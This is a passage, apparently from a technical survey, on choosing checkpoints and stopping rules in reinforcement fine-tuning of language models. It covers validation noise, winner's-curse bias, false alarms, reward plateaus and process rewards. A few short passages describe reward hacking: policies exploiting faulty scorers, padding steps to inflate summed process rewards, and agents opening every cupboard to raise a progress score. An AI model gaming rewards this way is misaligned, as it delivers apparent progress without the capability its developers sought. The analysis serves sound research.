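Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested what a small labelled set adds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on 17,398 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence jumped. The jump can be used to detect a collapse, but not every decline is so abrupt. When they held out about 174 problems (1%) with their true answers, ordinary early stopping found a checkpoint close to the best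 on every other test set. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of them, so the labelled problems did not have to match the final task exactly.

Using labels this way saves the best checkpoint but does not improve it. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained with true labels, which was still improving. Labels can also be used in the training itself. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that correcting selected problems substantially reduced collapse, but the experiment relied on knowing which votes were wrong.

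Without any labels, a developer can try to postpone the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of the problems with the strongest initial majorities and saw no collapse in three passes, which fits Ding's result for confident populations. Taking all the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model also stabilised training, with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes delivered far less of the update that true labels would give. With either method, the developer still cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. A labelled set of 174 problems is enough to show the peak here because the collapse is so large, but distinguishing neighbouring checkpoints near the peak is harder.

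## Choosing a checkpoint from noisy validation scores

Most stopping decisions depend on differences in quality much smaller than a collapse. Even if a validation score has none of the verifier faults described earlier, and so on average equals the quality the developer wants to measure, each measurement contains chance error. Near the peak of a run, this error is often larger than the real differences between checkpoints.

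### How large the error is

If the policy answers each of $n$ validation problems once and its true success rate is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for 30 problems, the size of AIME 2024, and 2.2 points for 500 problems, the size of MATH-500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 30 problems is consistent with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%.

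A developer with only 30 suitable problems can have the policy answer each one several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, shows how much this helps. Let $x_i$ be the policy's chance of solving problem $i$, and let $\sigma_i^2 = x_i(1-x_i)$ be the variance of a single attempt. With $K$ attempts at each problem, the variance of the measured accuracy is

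$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ comes from which problems happened to be in the validation set, so more attempts per problem do not reduce it. In Miller's worked example, the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. Four attempts per problem halve the total variance compared with one attempt, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it. So in this example, answering 30 problems any number of times measures accuracy no more precisely than answering 90 problems once each.

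A stopping rule, however, compares checkpoints on the same problems, so the noise from the choice of problems mostly cancels in the difference between their scores. The table continues Miller's example and assumes that the same problems are hard for both checkpoints.

| Problems | Attempts at each | Standard error of one accuracy (points) | Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints (points) |
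|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 16 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Making 16 attempts at each of 30 problems ranks two checkpoints about as well as making one attempt at each of 500 problems, but it gives a much less precise estimate of either checkpoint's accuracy.

In practice, nearly the same problems are hard for neighbouring checkpoints. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed two training runs at Meta that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. In comparisons between the runs, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from sampling one answer per task. Averaging 36 answers per task would therefore cut the total error to roughly a quarter.

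Repeated sampling has limits even for ranking checkpoints. If a checkpoint has improved only on the kind of problem in the validation set, more attempts measure that improvement more precisely but don't show whether it extends to other problems. Related problems also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

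Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove the sampling noise, although this would seem to take less compute than repeated attempts. At temperature zero the policy always picks its most probable next token. On a true-or-false question answered in one token, a policy with a 60% chance of being right therefore becomes always right, and one with a 40% chance becomes always wrong. In the worked example $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total error is as large as with a single random attempt, and further attempts can't reduce it. The score also measures a policy that behaves differently from the one in training.

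In Miller's example, two checkpoints must each generate about 13,000 answers for a one-point difference between their scores to equal two standard errors. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 512 answers per training step, so evaluating one checkpoint this precisely would take as many answers as 26 training steps.

### Why the best score is too good

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation score, and a high score is partly luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will exceed their true accuracy by 1.9 standard errors on average. If that accuracy is 50% and each checkpoint attempts each problem once, the highest score will average about 54% with 500 problems and 67% with 30.

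If the checkpoints are equally good, the developer loses nothing by keeping the winner, except an accurate idea of its quality. The choice matters when they differ. Let their true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurement errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed. On average, the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average checkpoint that is real is

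$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ point and $\sigma = 2$ points, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints appears to be 4.2 points better than average but is actually 0.8 points better. The same calculation applies when choosing among answers using a reward model with well-behaved noise.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 supervised runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They repeatedly split the test problems in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the last one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

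These models answered at temperature zero, so the bias came entirely from the choice of problems. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually adds sampling noise. In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the chosen checkpoint's score on separate test problems by 0.32 points, but that checkpoint was still not clearly better than the last one. The last checkpoint should not compare as well in an RLHF run that has gone well past its peak, where it may be one of the worst.

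For reinforcement learning, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint affects published results. The paper, from September, compares four ways of branching a model's reasoning during RLVR, with three models on mathematics and code, for 24 runs in all. It reports each run at the checkpoint with the best average over several benchmarks, then recalculates the scores under two other rules:

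- Taking each benchmark's own best checkpoint, so that one run's scores can come from three different models, raised the average by another 0.52 points.
- Using a fixed step for all the runs in a group gave averages about 1.3 points lower than the reported ones.

Part of the 1.3 points may be a real benefit of stopping at the right time. But the runs were evaluated every 20 steps on the same problems used for the reported scores. In the mathematics runs with the OLMo model, sampling noise in the average could be as large as one point. If so, picking the best of about 20 evaluations could produce most of the gap by itself. Small leads between methods also depended on how the checkpoint was chosen. In the same runs, two of the branching methods scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed step.

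Verma (2026), a practitioner, gives a more drastic example in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection, and at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. With 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped places in the ranking. Only the larger difference, between the best training method and the others, held up.

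Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of Verma's best model gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is far too small to explain that gap. Verma suspects a difference in the set-up, such as the choice of questions, the description of the search tool or the program that extracts the final answer. Such a change mid-run would look like a sudden improvement or collapse, so the developer should settle the whole evaluation procedure before training starts.

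A developer can correct for the inflated winning score by scoring the chosen checkpoint again on problems not used to choose it. This gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, but it doesn't recover a better checkpoint that scored lower by chance. To reduce that risk, the developer can keep the five or so highest-scoring checkpoints and use the remaining evaluation budget to test them further.

### False alarms on a flat curve

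Chance errors can also end a run too early. For example, a rule might stop training after two successive declines in the validation score. If true accuracy is constant and the errors are independent, all six possible orders of any three successive scores are equally likely (ignoring ties). One of these orders is a double decline, so any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of meeting the stopping rule by chance. The probability that this happens at least once grows quickly over a run.

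| Evaluations in the run | Chance of two successive declines | Chance of three successive declines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 8% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

On a perfectly flat curve, these percentages are the same for a validation set of 30 problems as for one of 5,000, because the rule counts every decline, however small. A larger set helps once the curve has a slope. If true accuracy rises by half a standard error between evaluations, a double decline occurs in about 6% of triples instead of 17%. With 30 problems, half a standard error is more than 4 points, which is faster than most useful progress. With 500 problems, it's about 1 point.

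The ordinary patience rule stops even sooner on a flat curve because it only requires that scores fail to reach a new best, not that they decline. With a patience of two, it triggers in a third of the triples and in 99.7% of runs with ten evaluations. Stopping is what the developer wants if the curve will stay flat, but it's a mistake if the curve is flat only because learning has not begun.

Stopping too early can do more harm than stopping too late. A rule that stops too late wastes computation, but the best checkpoint is already saved. If the rule stops too early, all the later gains are lost, and the run's records don't show how large they would have been.

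All these calculations assume that the errors at different evaluations are independent. The chance selection of validation problems violates this assumption, but harmlessly, because it shifts every score by about the same amount. This reduces the winner's inflation below 1.9 standard errors, to about 1.5 in Miller's example, and leaves the false alarms unchanged. Slow drift is more harmful. A policy may pick up a habit that hurts on the validation problems and lose it 100 steps later, so several successive scores are low together. In the extreme case, where each change in the score is an independent coin toss, two successive declines have a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/6, and three have a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/24. Longer patience then prevents far fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

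Smoothing the curve can make two training runs easier to tell apart, but it makes a rule that counts declines less reliable on a flat curve. When Wang averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints, the difference between the two runs on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, without generating any more answers. However, a five-evaluation average falls whenever the newest score is lower than the one it replaces. Two successive changes in the average depend on different scores, so they are independent, and the chance of two declines in a row on a flat curve rises to 1/4. Smoothing also delays the detection of a peak.

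A better rule would depend on the size of the decline. It could compare the current checkpoint with the best one so far, problem by problem, and stop training only if the current one is worse by at least two standard errors of the difference. Repeated checks would still cause some false alarms, and the best checkpoint's lucky score would cause more unless the developer evaluated that checkpoint again.

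### EvalStop: a decline rule in a simulator

The rule that stops after two declines still did very well in Zhang and colleagues' simulator. Their system, EvalStop, presented in June 2026, manages a cloud platform where many customers share processors. When it ends a job, it keeps the best checkpoint and gives the job's processors to other jobs.

The simulator generates score curves without training any models. In the main experiment, 80% of the 200 jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the planned length and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other RLHF runs, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The platform evaluated each run after every 15% of its planned length. The table compares EvalStop with rules that ignore the evaluation score.

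| Rule | Precision: share of stopped jobs that were overoptimising | Recall: share of overoptimising jobs that it stopped | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 50% or 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed-time rule stops every healthy RLHF job, while EvalStop stops about 2.3% of them. The fixed-time rule's false positive rate is only 64.5%, so the denominator must also include the other kinds of fine-tuning job, which the rule does not stop.

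The fixed-time rule would have been the best choice if saving computation were the only goal. Stopping at 50% saved 46.5% of the planned computation, compared with 9.9% for EvalStop, which waits for two declines after the peak. The peak came so late that those declines used up most of the remaining run. Training loss was nearly useless for deciding when to stop because it levelled off at about the same time in healthy and overoptimising runs.

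Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise in the evaluation score. The last column is rescaled to healthy RLHF jobs as above.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | Healthy RLHF jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 11% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 18% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 22% |

If the score is an accuracy near 50% with one answer per problem, noise of 0.01 corresponds to a validation set of about 2,500 problems, noise of 0.05 to 100, and noise of 0.09 to 30. EvalStop would therefore work very well with a large validation set but would stop roughly a fifth of healthy runs with a very small one.

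Even these figures depend on curves that suit the rule. A steady fall of 0.20 over the last 35% of a run amounts to nearly 0.09 between evaluations, which is easy to see when the noise is 0.03. The healthy runs keep rising, so the simulator contains no RLHF run that stays flat for most of its length and no healthy run that dips and recovers. On a flat curve with six evaluations, two successive declines would occur by chance 52% of the time. The simulated noise is also normally distributed and independent from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slowly drifting noise would probably increase false positives, and they call a replay on records of real training runs the main missing test.

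The settings would also need to change with the evaluation schedule. Evaluating after every 5% of a run instead of every 15% raised the share of planned computation saved from 9.9% to 24.1%. But the real change between two evaluations is then a third as large, the noise is the same, and there are three times as many chances for a false alarm. The experiment did not measure how many healthy runs were ended by evaluating more often. Patience can also be too long for the schedule. At the 15% interval, a rule that waited for four declines almost never fired, because a run that peaks at 60% of its length has too few evaluations left.

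### Scoring checkpoints with the hardest training questions

Since precise validation is expensive, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose doing without it. Reinforcement training already generates and grades thousands of answers, and their method reuses those grades. To score a checkpoint:

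1. Take the training questions from the steps just before the checkpoint was saved (100 steps in the main experiments), with the eight answers that the policy gave to each.
2. For each answer, average the negative log-probability of its tokens. A high value means that the policy was unsure of what it was writing. Average the eight values to get the question's uncertainty.
3. Keep the most uncertain $p$% of the questions, with $p$ usually between 3 and 10.
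4. Average the rewards on those questions.

The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. The method emphasizes hard questions on the assumption that they better distinguish between checkpoints, since every decent checkpoint solves the easy ones. It measures difficulty with the current policy, so the set of hard questions changes as the policy learns.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. They trained each model on each problem set three times, for 1,000 steps with ten checkpoints per run. They compared their method of picking a checkpoint with four others, including picking the highest validation reward, the highest average training reward or the last checkpoint. They measured accuracy on four test sets, for 36 comparisons in total. Their method had the highest mean accuracy, alone or tied,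 in 21 of them (they report 20).

That record is good partly because they tuned $p$ for each model and training set on MATH-500, one of the four test sets. The method came first or tied in 8 of 9 comparisons on MATH-500 and in 13 of 27 on the other three test sets, still well above the roughly one in five expected by chance. Many of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on grade-school problems, the method's accuracy on AMC 2023, a small competition set, was 7.5% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, against 6.7% for the last checkpoint. On MATH-500, the same model scored 20.3% with the method's checkpoint and 21.5% with the one chosen by validation reward.

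The score is also noisy. If each step uses eight questions, 100 steps use 800, and the top 3% is only 24 questions. With eight answers per question and difficulties spread as in Miller's example, the standard error is 6.6 points. Checkpoints are also scored on different questions, so one may score higher because its questions were easier, which can't happen with a fixed validation set. The method takes very little extra computation, so it is useful for narrowing a long list of checkpoints before a proper evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to decide when to stop training, but they tested it only on finished runs.

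The method also has no independent score to protect it from errors in the reward. The experiments used mathematics problems with reliable answers, where a high reward on hard questions usually means the policy solved them. If the scorer is faulty, the policy may earn full reward on the hard questions by exploiting the fault. In Egashira and colleagues' "python" runs, for example, the method would have favoured checkpoints that could no longer do the arithmetic.

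## Rewards that arrive only at the end: long plateaus before improvement

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the reward usually comes only at the end of an answer, and accuracy on hard tasks can stay near zero for hundreds of steps before climbing abruptly. A developer who sees a flat validation curve therefore can't tell whether learning has finished or hasn't begun, even if the scores have no noise. This problem is rare in supervised learning because every token in the training data has a known target and provides a learning signal from the first step.

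### One score for thousands of tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its reward. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, regardless of the answer's length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that a typical answer to a grade-school mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the AIME 2025 competition, and in one set-up, agents that repair software used about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns.

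A simple model shows the effect of giving a reward only at the end. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens. For each token, the policy chooses between two equally likely options, whose probabilities are controlled by a separate weight. Only one token decides whether the answer is right. Right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The update to each weight multiplies this advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is +½ for one option and −½ for the other.

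- At the decisive token, the right option gives (+1)(+½) and the wrong one gives (−1)(−½). Both equal +½, so every answer pushes this weight the right way.
- At every other token, the choice has nothing to do with the advantage. The push is +½ or −½ at random, with a mean of zero and a variance of ¼.

The signal is therefore ½ however long the answer is, while the variance of the noise is $(L-1)/4$. Averaging over $N$ answers divides that variance by $N$, so

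$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{1/2}{\sqrt{(L-1)/4N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{L}}.$$

Going from 500 tokens to 23,000 lowers the ratio by a factor of 6.8, and the policy needs 46 times as many answers to restore it. (Zhang puts the loss over 100 turns at a factor of about 100, which fits this model if the ratio compares variances. In standard deviations the factor is 10.)

In a real network the tokens share weights and more than one of them matters, but the growth in noise matches measurements. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics problem 128 times and computed the gradient from each answer. The squared distance between an answer's gradient and the average gradient grew in proportion to the answer's length.

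GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If all answers are equally long, this shrinks signal and noise alike and leaves their ratio unchanged. It also makes the average update smaller as answers grow, which they usually do during training, so a curve can flatten while the policy could still improve a lot. The weighting can change how quickly a run improves. On a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. With a weighting that He, Luo and colleagues designed to reduce the noise, it reached the same accuracy in 375. The two runs would need different patience settings, even though the model, task and reward are the same.

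### Groups that teach nothing

A more basic obstacle than noise is that groups with all right or all wrong answers provide no signal. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt and $G$ the group size. The group carries a signal with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

The table applies this to a run with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, assuming every prompt has the same success rate.

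| Success rate | Groups that carry a signal | Useful groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | nearly 100% | 64 |
| 10% | 81% | 52 |
| 1% | 15% | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | one every 10 steps |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | one every 100 steps |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups give no learning signal, which is 4.2% for groups of 16 and 8.3% for groups of 8. A single right answer is enough for a fairly strong signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of right answers in a group of $G$. One right answer in 16 gives 0.24, about half the 0.5 of an even split.

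*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps, because the task was far too hard for the model and every answer in every group was wrong. In another small experiment, reported in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of grade-school problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, about 40 of the 6,400 groups of 8 in a 200-step run would carry a signal. Adding three examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups carry a signal. The model already had much of the ability, so a developer who judged the task by the first prompt would have underestimated the model.

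The same arithmetic helps to explain why progress, when it comes, looks sudden. While successes are rare, the number of useful groups is proportional to $p$. The effect of each one on $p$ is also proportional to $p$, because probabilities near zero are slow to move. The average growth is then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx c\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1 - c\,p_0 t},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate and $c$ depends on the learning rate and group size. The rise comes at about $t^* = 1/(c\,p_0)$. If $p_0$ is 0.1%, the success rate has only reached 0.2% halfway through the wait, and it reaches 1% when nine tenths of the wait is over. A starting rate ten times lower makes the wait ten times longer. The formula describes the average course for one prompt. It ignores the luck of sampling and any help from progress on other prompts, and it no longer applies once successes are common.

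An ordinary validation score would miss most of this early growth. A model with a 0.2% success rate gets one problem right on average in a set of 500, and none 37% of the time. Training produces 1,024 answers per step in the example above, so counting successes over the last 50 steps is far more sensitive.

### A flat run that suddenly improves

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced long plateaus under controlled conditions. Their main task came from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, failed all 100 test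 problems even with 128 attempts at each.

Training used 742 other problems from the family, with 48 prompts per step and 16 answers to each. The outcome depended on the reward:

1. With a reward of 1 for passing every test case and 0 otherwise, the run stagnated, as the formula for silent groups predicts.
2. With a reward equal to the share of test cases passed, the reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
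3. When the researchers used the second reward for a warm-up of about 100 steps and then switched to the first, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then shot up to nearly 100%.

The run used no KL penalty, so that cannot have caused the plateau. At the paper's stated speed, 450 steps took about 32 hours on 16 H100 processors. With an evaluation every 25 steps, early stopping would have needed a patience of about 18 evaluations to avoid ending the run before the rise.

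The same shape appeared when a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on HAS and when Qwen learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. Qwen could solve a few of the bouncing-ball problems from the start, so it needed no warm-up, and its full-pass rate jumped to about 70% near step 200.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term from supervised learning for when a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to generalise. During that delay, a developer sees a low training loss and a poor validation score. In the reinforcement runs, training and validation performance are both flat, so the developer learns nothing by comparing them.

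Training for longer does not always end the plateau. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the share of test cases passed also rose a little and levelled off, but the full-pass rate never left zero. During the plateau, a developer cannot reliably tell this run from the successful one by the partial reward. A few complete successes would be better evidence, but at a rate of 0.01%, a batch of 768 answers contains one only every 13 steps on average.

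Once the reward has risen, the risk is stopping too late. On REGEX, another task family, continued training after the model had mastered the task led to a collapse, and Sun and colleagues recommend stabilising the run or stopping early at that point. A single patience value cannot suit both the plateau and the period after the rise. The developer could start the patience count only after a clear improvement and set a separate limit on how long to wait for one. That limit would depend on the budget, and a run like PREPEND would use the whole allowance.

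### How the mix of problems sets the length of a plateau

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that gives the length of such plateaus in a simplified setting. A one-layer transformer has to track a state through $L$ operations, such as a position through $L$ moves. It can already carry out any single operation but must learn which one to apply at each step. It earns a reward only if the final state is right.

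Let $\Delta$ be the probability of taking a step correctly minus the probability of hitting one particular wrong state by chance. For a problem with $L$ steps, the expected reward is then close to $\Delta^L$, and the learning signal is proportional to $\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$. The table shows the reward for problems of three lengths.

| $\Delta$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.004% |
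| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Between the first two rows of the table, each step becomes much more reliable, yet the reward on 45-step problems stays below 1%, so that curve looks flat while the model improves. The table overstates the reward on long problems, because the same weights give a lower $\Delta$ when there are more operations to choose from.

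Training on a mixture lets the short problems drive this hidden progress, but their own signal contains the factor $1-\Delta$ and fades as the model masters them. If the next length is far away, the signal has nearly vanished before the longer problems produce any of their own. Huang, Wen and colleagues count a length as mastered at a reward of 99% and as visible at 1%. When each length is a large multiple $R$ of the one before, the wait from mastering one length to visible reward on the next is, up to logarithmic factors,

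$$\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of possible states, $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest problem, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constant $C$ depends on the model's pretrained skill at single steps and is also roughly the number of steps it can learn to chain together from scratch. For a problem of length $L$, the rise from visible reward to mastery takes at most about $(L_{\max}/\eta)\,L$ training steps, far less than the wait before it. If $R$ is moderate, the exponent in the wait drops to at most $CR/(C+R)-1$. With $C = 10$ and $R = 2$, it falls from 9 to at most 0.67.

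Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models trained to multiply numbers, again without a KL penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. On five-digit numbers, its accuracy was zero in all 40 evaluations over 1,000 steps. In mixtures with small gaps between the digit lengths, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the one before it. With large gaps, the curves had long plateaus, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

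The theorem shows that the average reward can plateau before learning ends. In a mixture of three equally common lengths, it can plateau near 33% and again near 67%, and each plateau would look like the end of learning. A developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many steps to wait, because nobody knows $C$ or $d$ for a real task. The theorem also assumes that training follows the exact average gradient, so it leaves out the silent groups, which can only lengthen the wait.

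### When saturation really is the end

By contrast, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) argue in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training* for stopping GRPO runs sooner than most developers do. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one set of mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For all four models, the reward rose slowly for the first tenth of an epoch and steeply for the next tenth, then levelled off. The models had made 70–80% of their total gain before the plateau.

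Their stopping rule compares recent progress with all progress so far. With $r_t$ as the training reward at step $t$ and $k$ as the length of a window, training stops when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t-k}]}{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_1]} \le \delta.$$

Suppose the reward began at 0.20, was 0.59 one window ago and is now 0.60. The last window contributed 0.01 of the total gain of 0.40, or 2.5%, so a 5% threshold would end the run. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues advise stopping at 70–80% of an epoch, well after the plateau begins, which saves 20–30% of a one-epoch run. They do not recommend values for $k$ and $\delta$ or report any runs that the rule stopped.

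This advice is reasonable when the model already solves some of the problems. At a success rate of 20%, most groups provide a training signal from the first step, so there is no long wait for a first success. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so their advantages become zero and learning slows. The plateau then has a known cause, and more training on the same problems will produce little further improvement.

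The rule fails on tasks that the model almost never solves. If every reward so far is zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero. If the reward is barely above its starting value, both parts of the ratio are mostly noise, and a chance dip can end the run. The rule can also stop a run that is improving steadily. When the reward rises in a straight line, the ratio is $k/t$, so a window of 5% of an epoch and a threshold of 10% would stop the run halfway through the epoch, even though the reward was still rising at the same rate.

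Ghosh and colleagues also propose a formula for predicting the plateau from early data,

$$R(t, M) = R_{\text{steady}}\left(1 - e^{-t/M^{0.3}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the model's size. This curve is steepest at the very start, so it can't represent a slow beginning, not even the mild one in their own runs. Fitted to the long flat stretch in Sun and colleagues' main run, it would put the final reward below 1%.

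Another limitation is that the rule tracks training reward, not accuracy on held-out problems, so it could miss a decline in quality. The paper also covers only one dataset and one training method, and lists code, tool use and long-horizon planning among the things still to test. Stopping at a fixed fraction of an epoch may also not transfer to larger runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 1.6 epochs, so stopping at 75% of an epoch would have ended its run near step 4,900, before the jump at step 8,200 that came with a higher length limit.

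To help distinguish a plateau before learning from one after it, a developer should count groups in which every answer fails separately from groups in which every answer succeeds. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on competition mathematics with groups of 8, in which 58.8% of 16,882 steps produced a group with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. That share alone doesn't distinguish the two plateaus, because problems the model solves on every attempt and problems it fails on every attempt both produce identical rewards.

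| Groups while the reward is flat | Likely state of the run | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, without a single success | No learning signal | Change the prompt, the problems or the reward |
| Nearly all wrong, with successes becoming more common | Before the rise | Continue within a fixed budget |
| Nearly all right | Saturated | Stop, or add harder problems |
| Some all right, some all wrong, few mixed | Easy problems learned, hard ones not | Judge each difficulty level separately |
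| Many mixed | A signal, but no progress | Check the verifier, the noise and the KL penalty |

### Rewards for single steps

A developer can try to shorten a plateau by rewarding progress within an answer. The simplest such reward is the share of test cases passed, which Sun and colleagues used for their warm-up. It got the HAS run started, but it would have been a bad guide to when to stop, because it levelled off after about 100 steps, when almost no program worked and the real improvement was still 450 steps away. With a warm-up, the developer also has to choose when to switch rewards.

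In mathematics there are no test cases for half-finished reasoning, so developers often train a process reward model, a network that scores each step. This model is a second proxy, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Zhang describes one such exploit, which the method PURE aims to prevent. If an answer's value is the sum of its step scores, a policy can gain by adding safe steps that contribute nothing. Suppose a sound solution has two steps that score 0.9 each, while a flawed one has three such steps and an error that scores 0.1. The flawed solution gets the higher total, 2.8 against 1.8. PURE uses the lowest step score instead, which gives the sound solution 0.9 and the flawed one 0.1.

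A learned score can provide a signal even when the outcome provides none. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) trains agents on household tasks in a simulated home and uses a model to estimate whether each step made progress. In the first iteration, this model could separate useful steps from idle ones in groups where all eight attempts failed. Steps that explored a new place or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. Favoring these steps makes sense when the agent has to find an object, but the agent could learn to exploit the score by opening every cupboard, whether or not the task required it.

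In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Tan, Yang and colleagues score each action with the policy itself instead of a separate network. They give the policy the successful end of an episode and measure how probable it then rates each of its actions. Actions rated more probable than the episode's average get extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate on household tasks from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4%, and on a simulated shopping site from 66.1% to 73.8%. But the method multiplies its step weights by the final reward, so if failure earns zero, a group of failures still produces no signal. The method therefore speeds up learning but does not remove the plateau before the first success.

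If the developer uses step scores only for the updates, the outcome on held-out tasks remains as good a measure for deciding when to stop as it was before, and a shorter plateau makes it easier to interpret. Stopping when the step scores level off adds a second proxy to a decision that the first proxy already made difficult.

### Estimating value partway through

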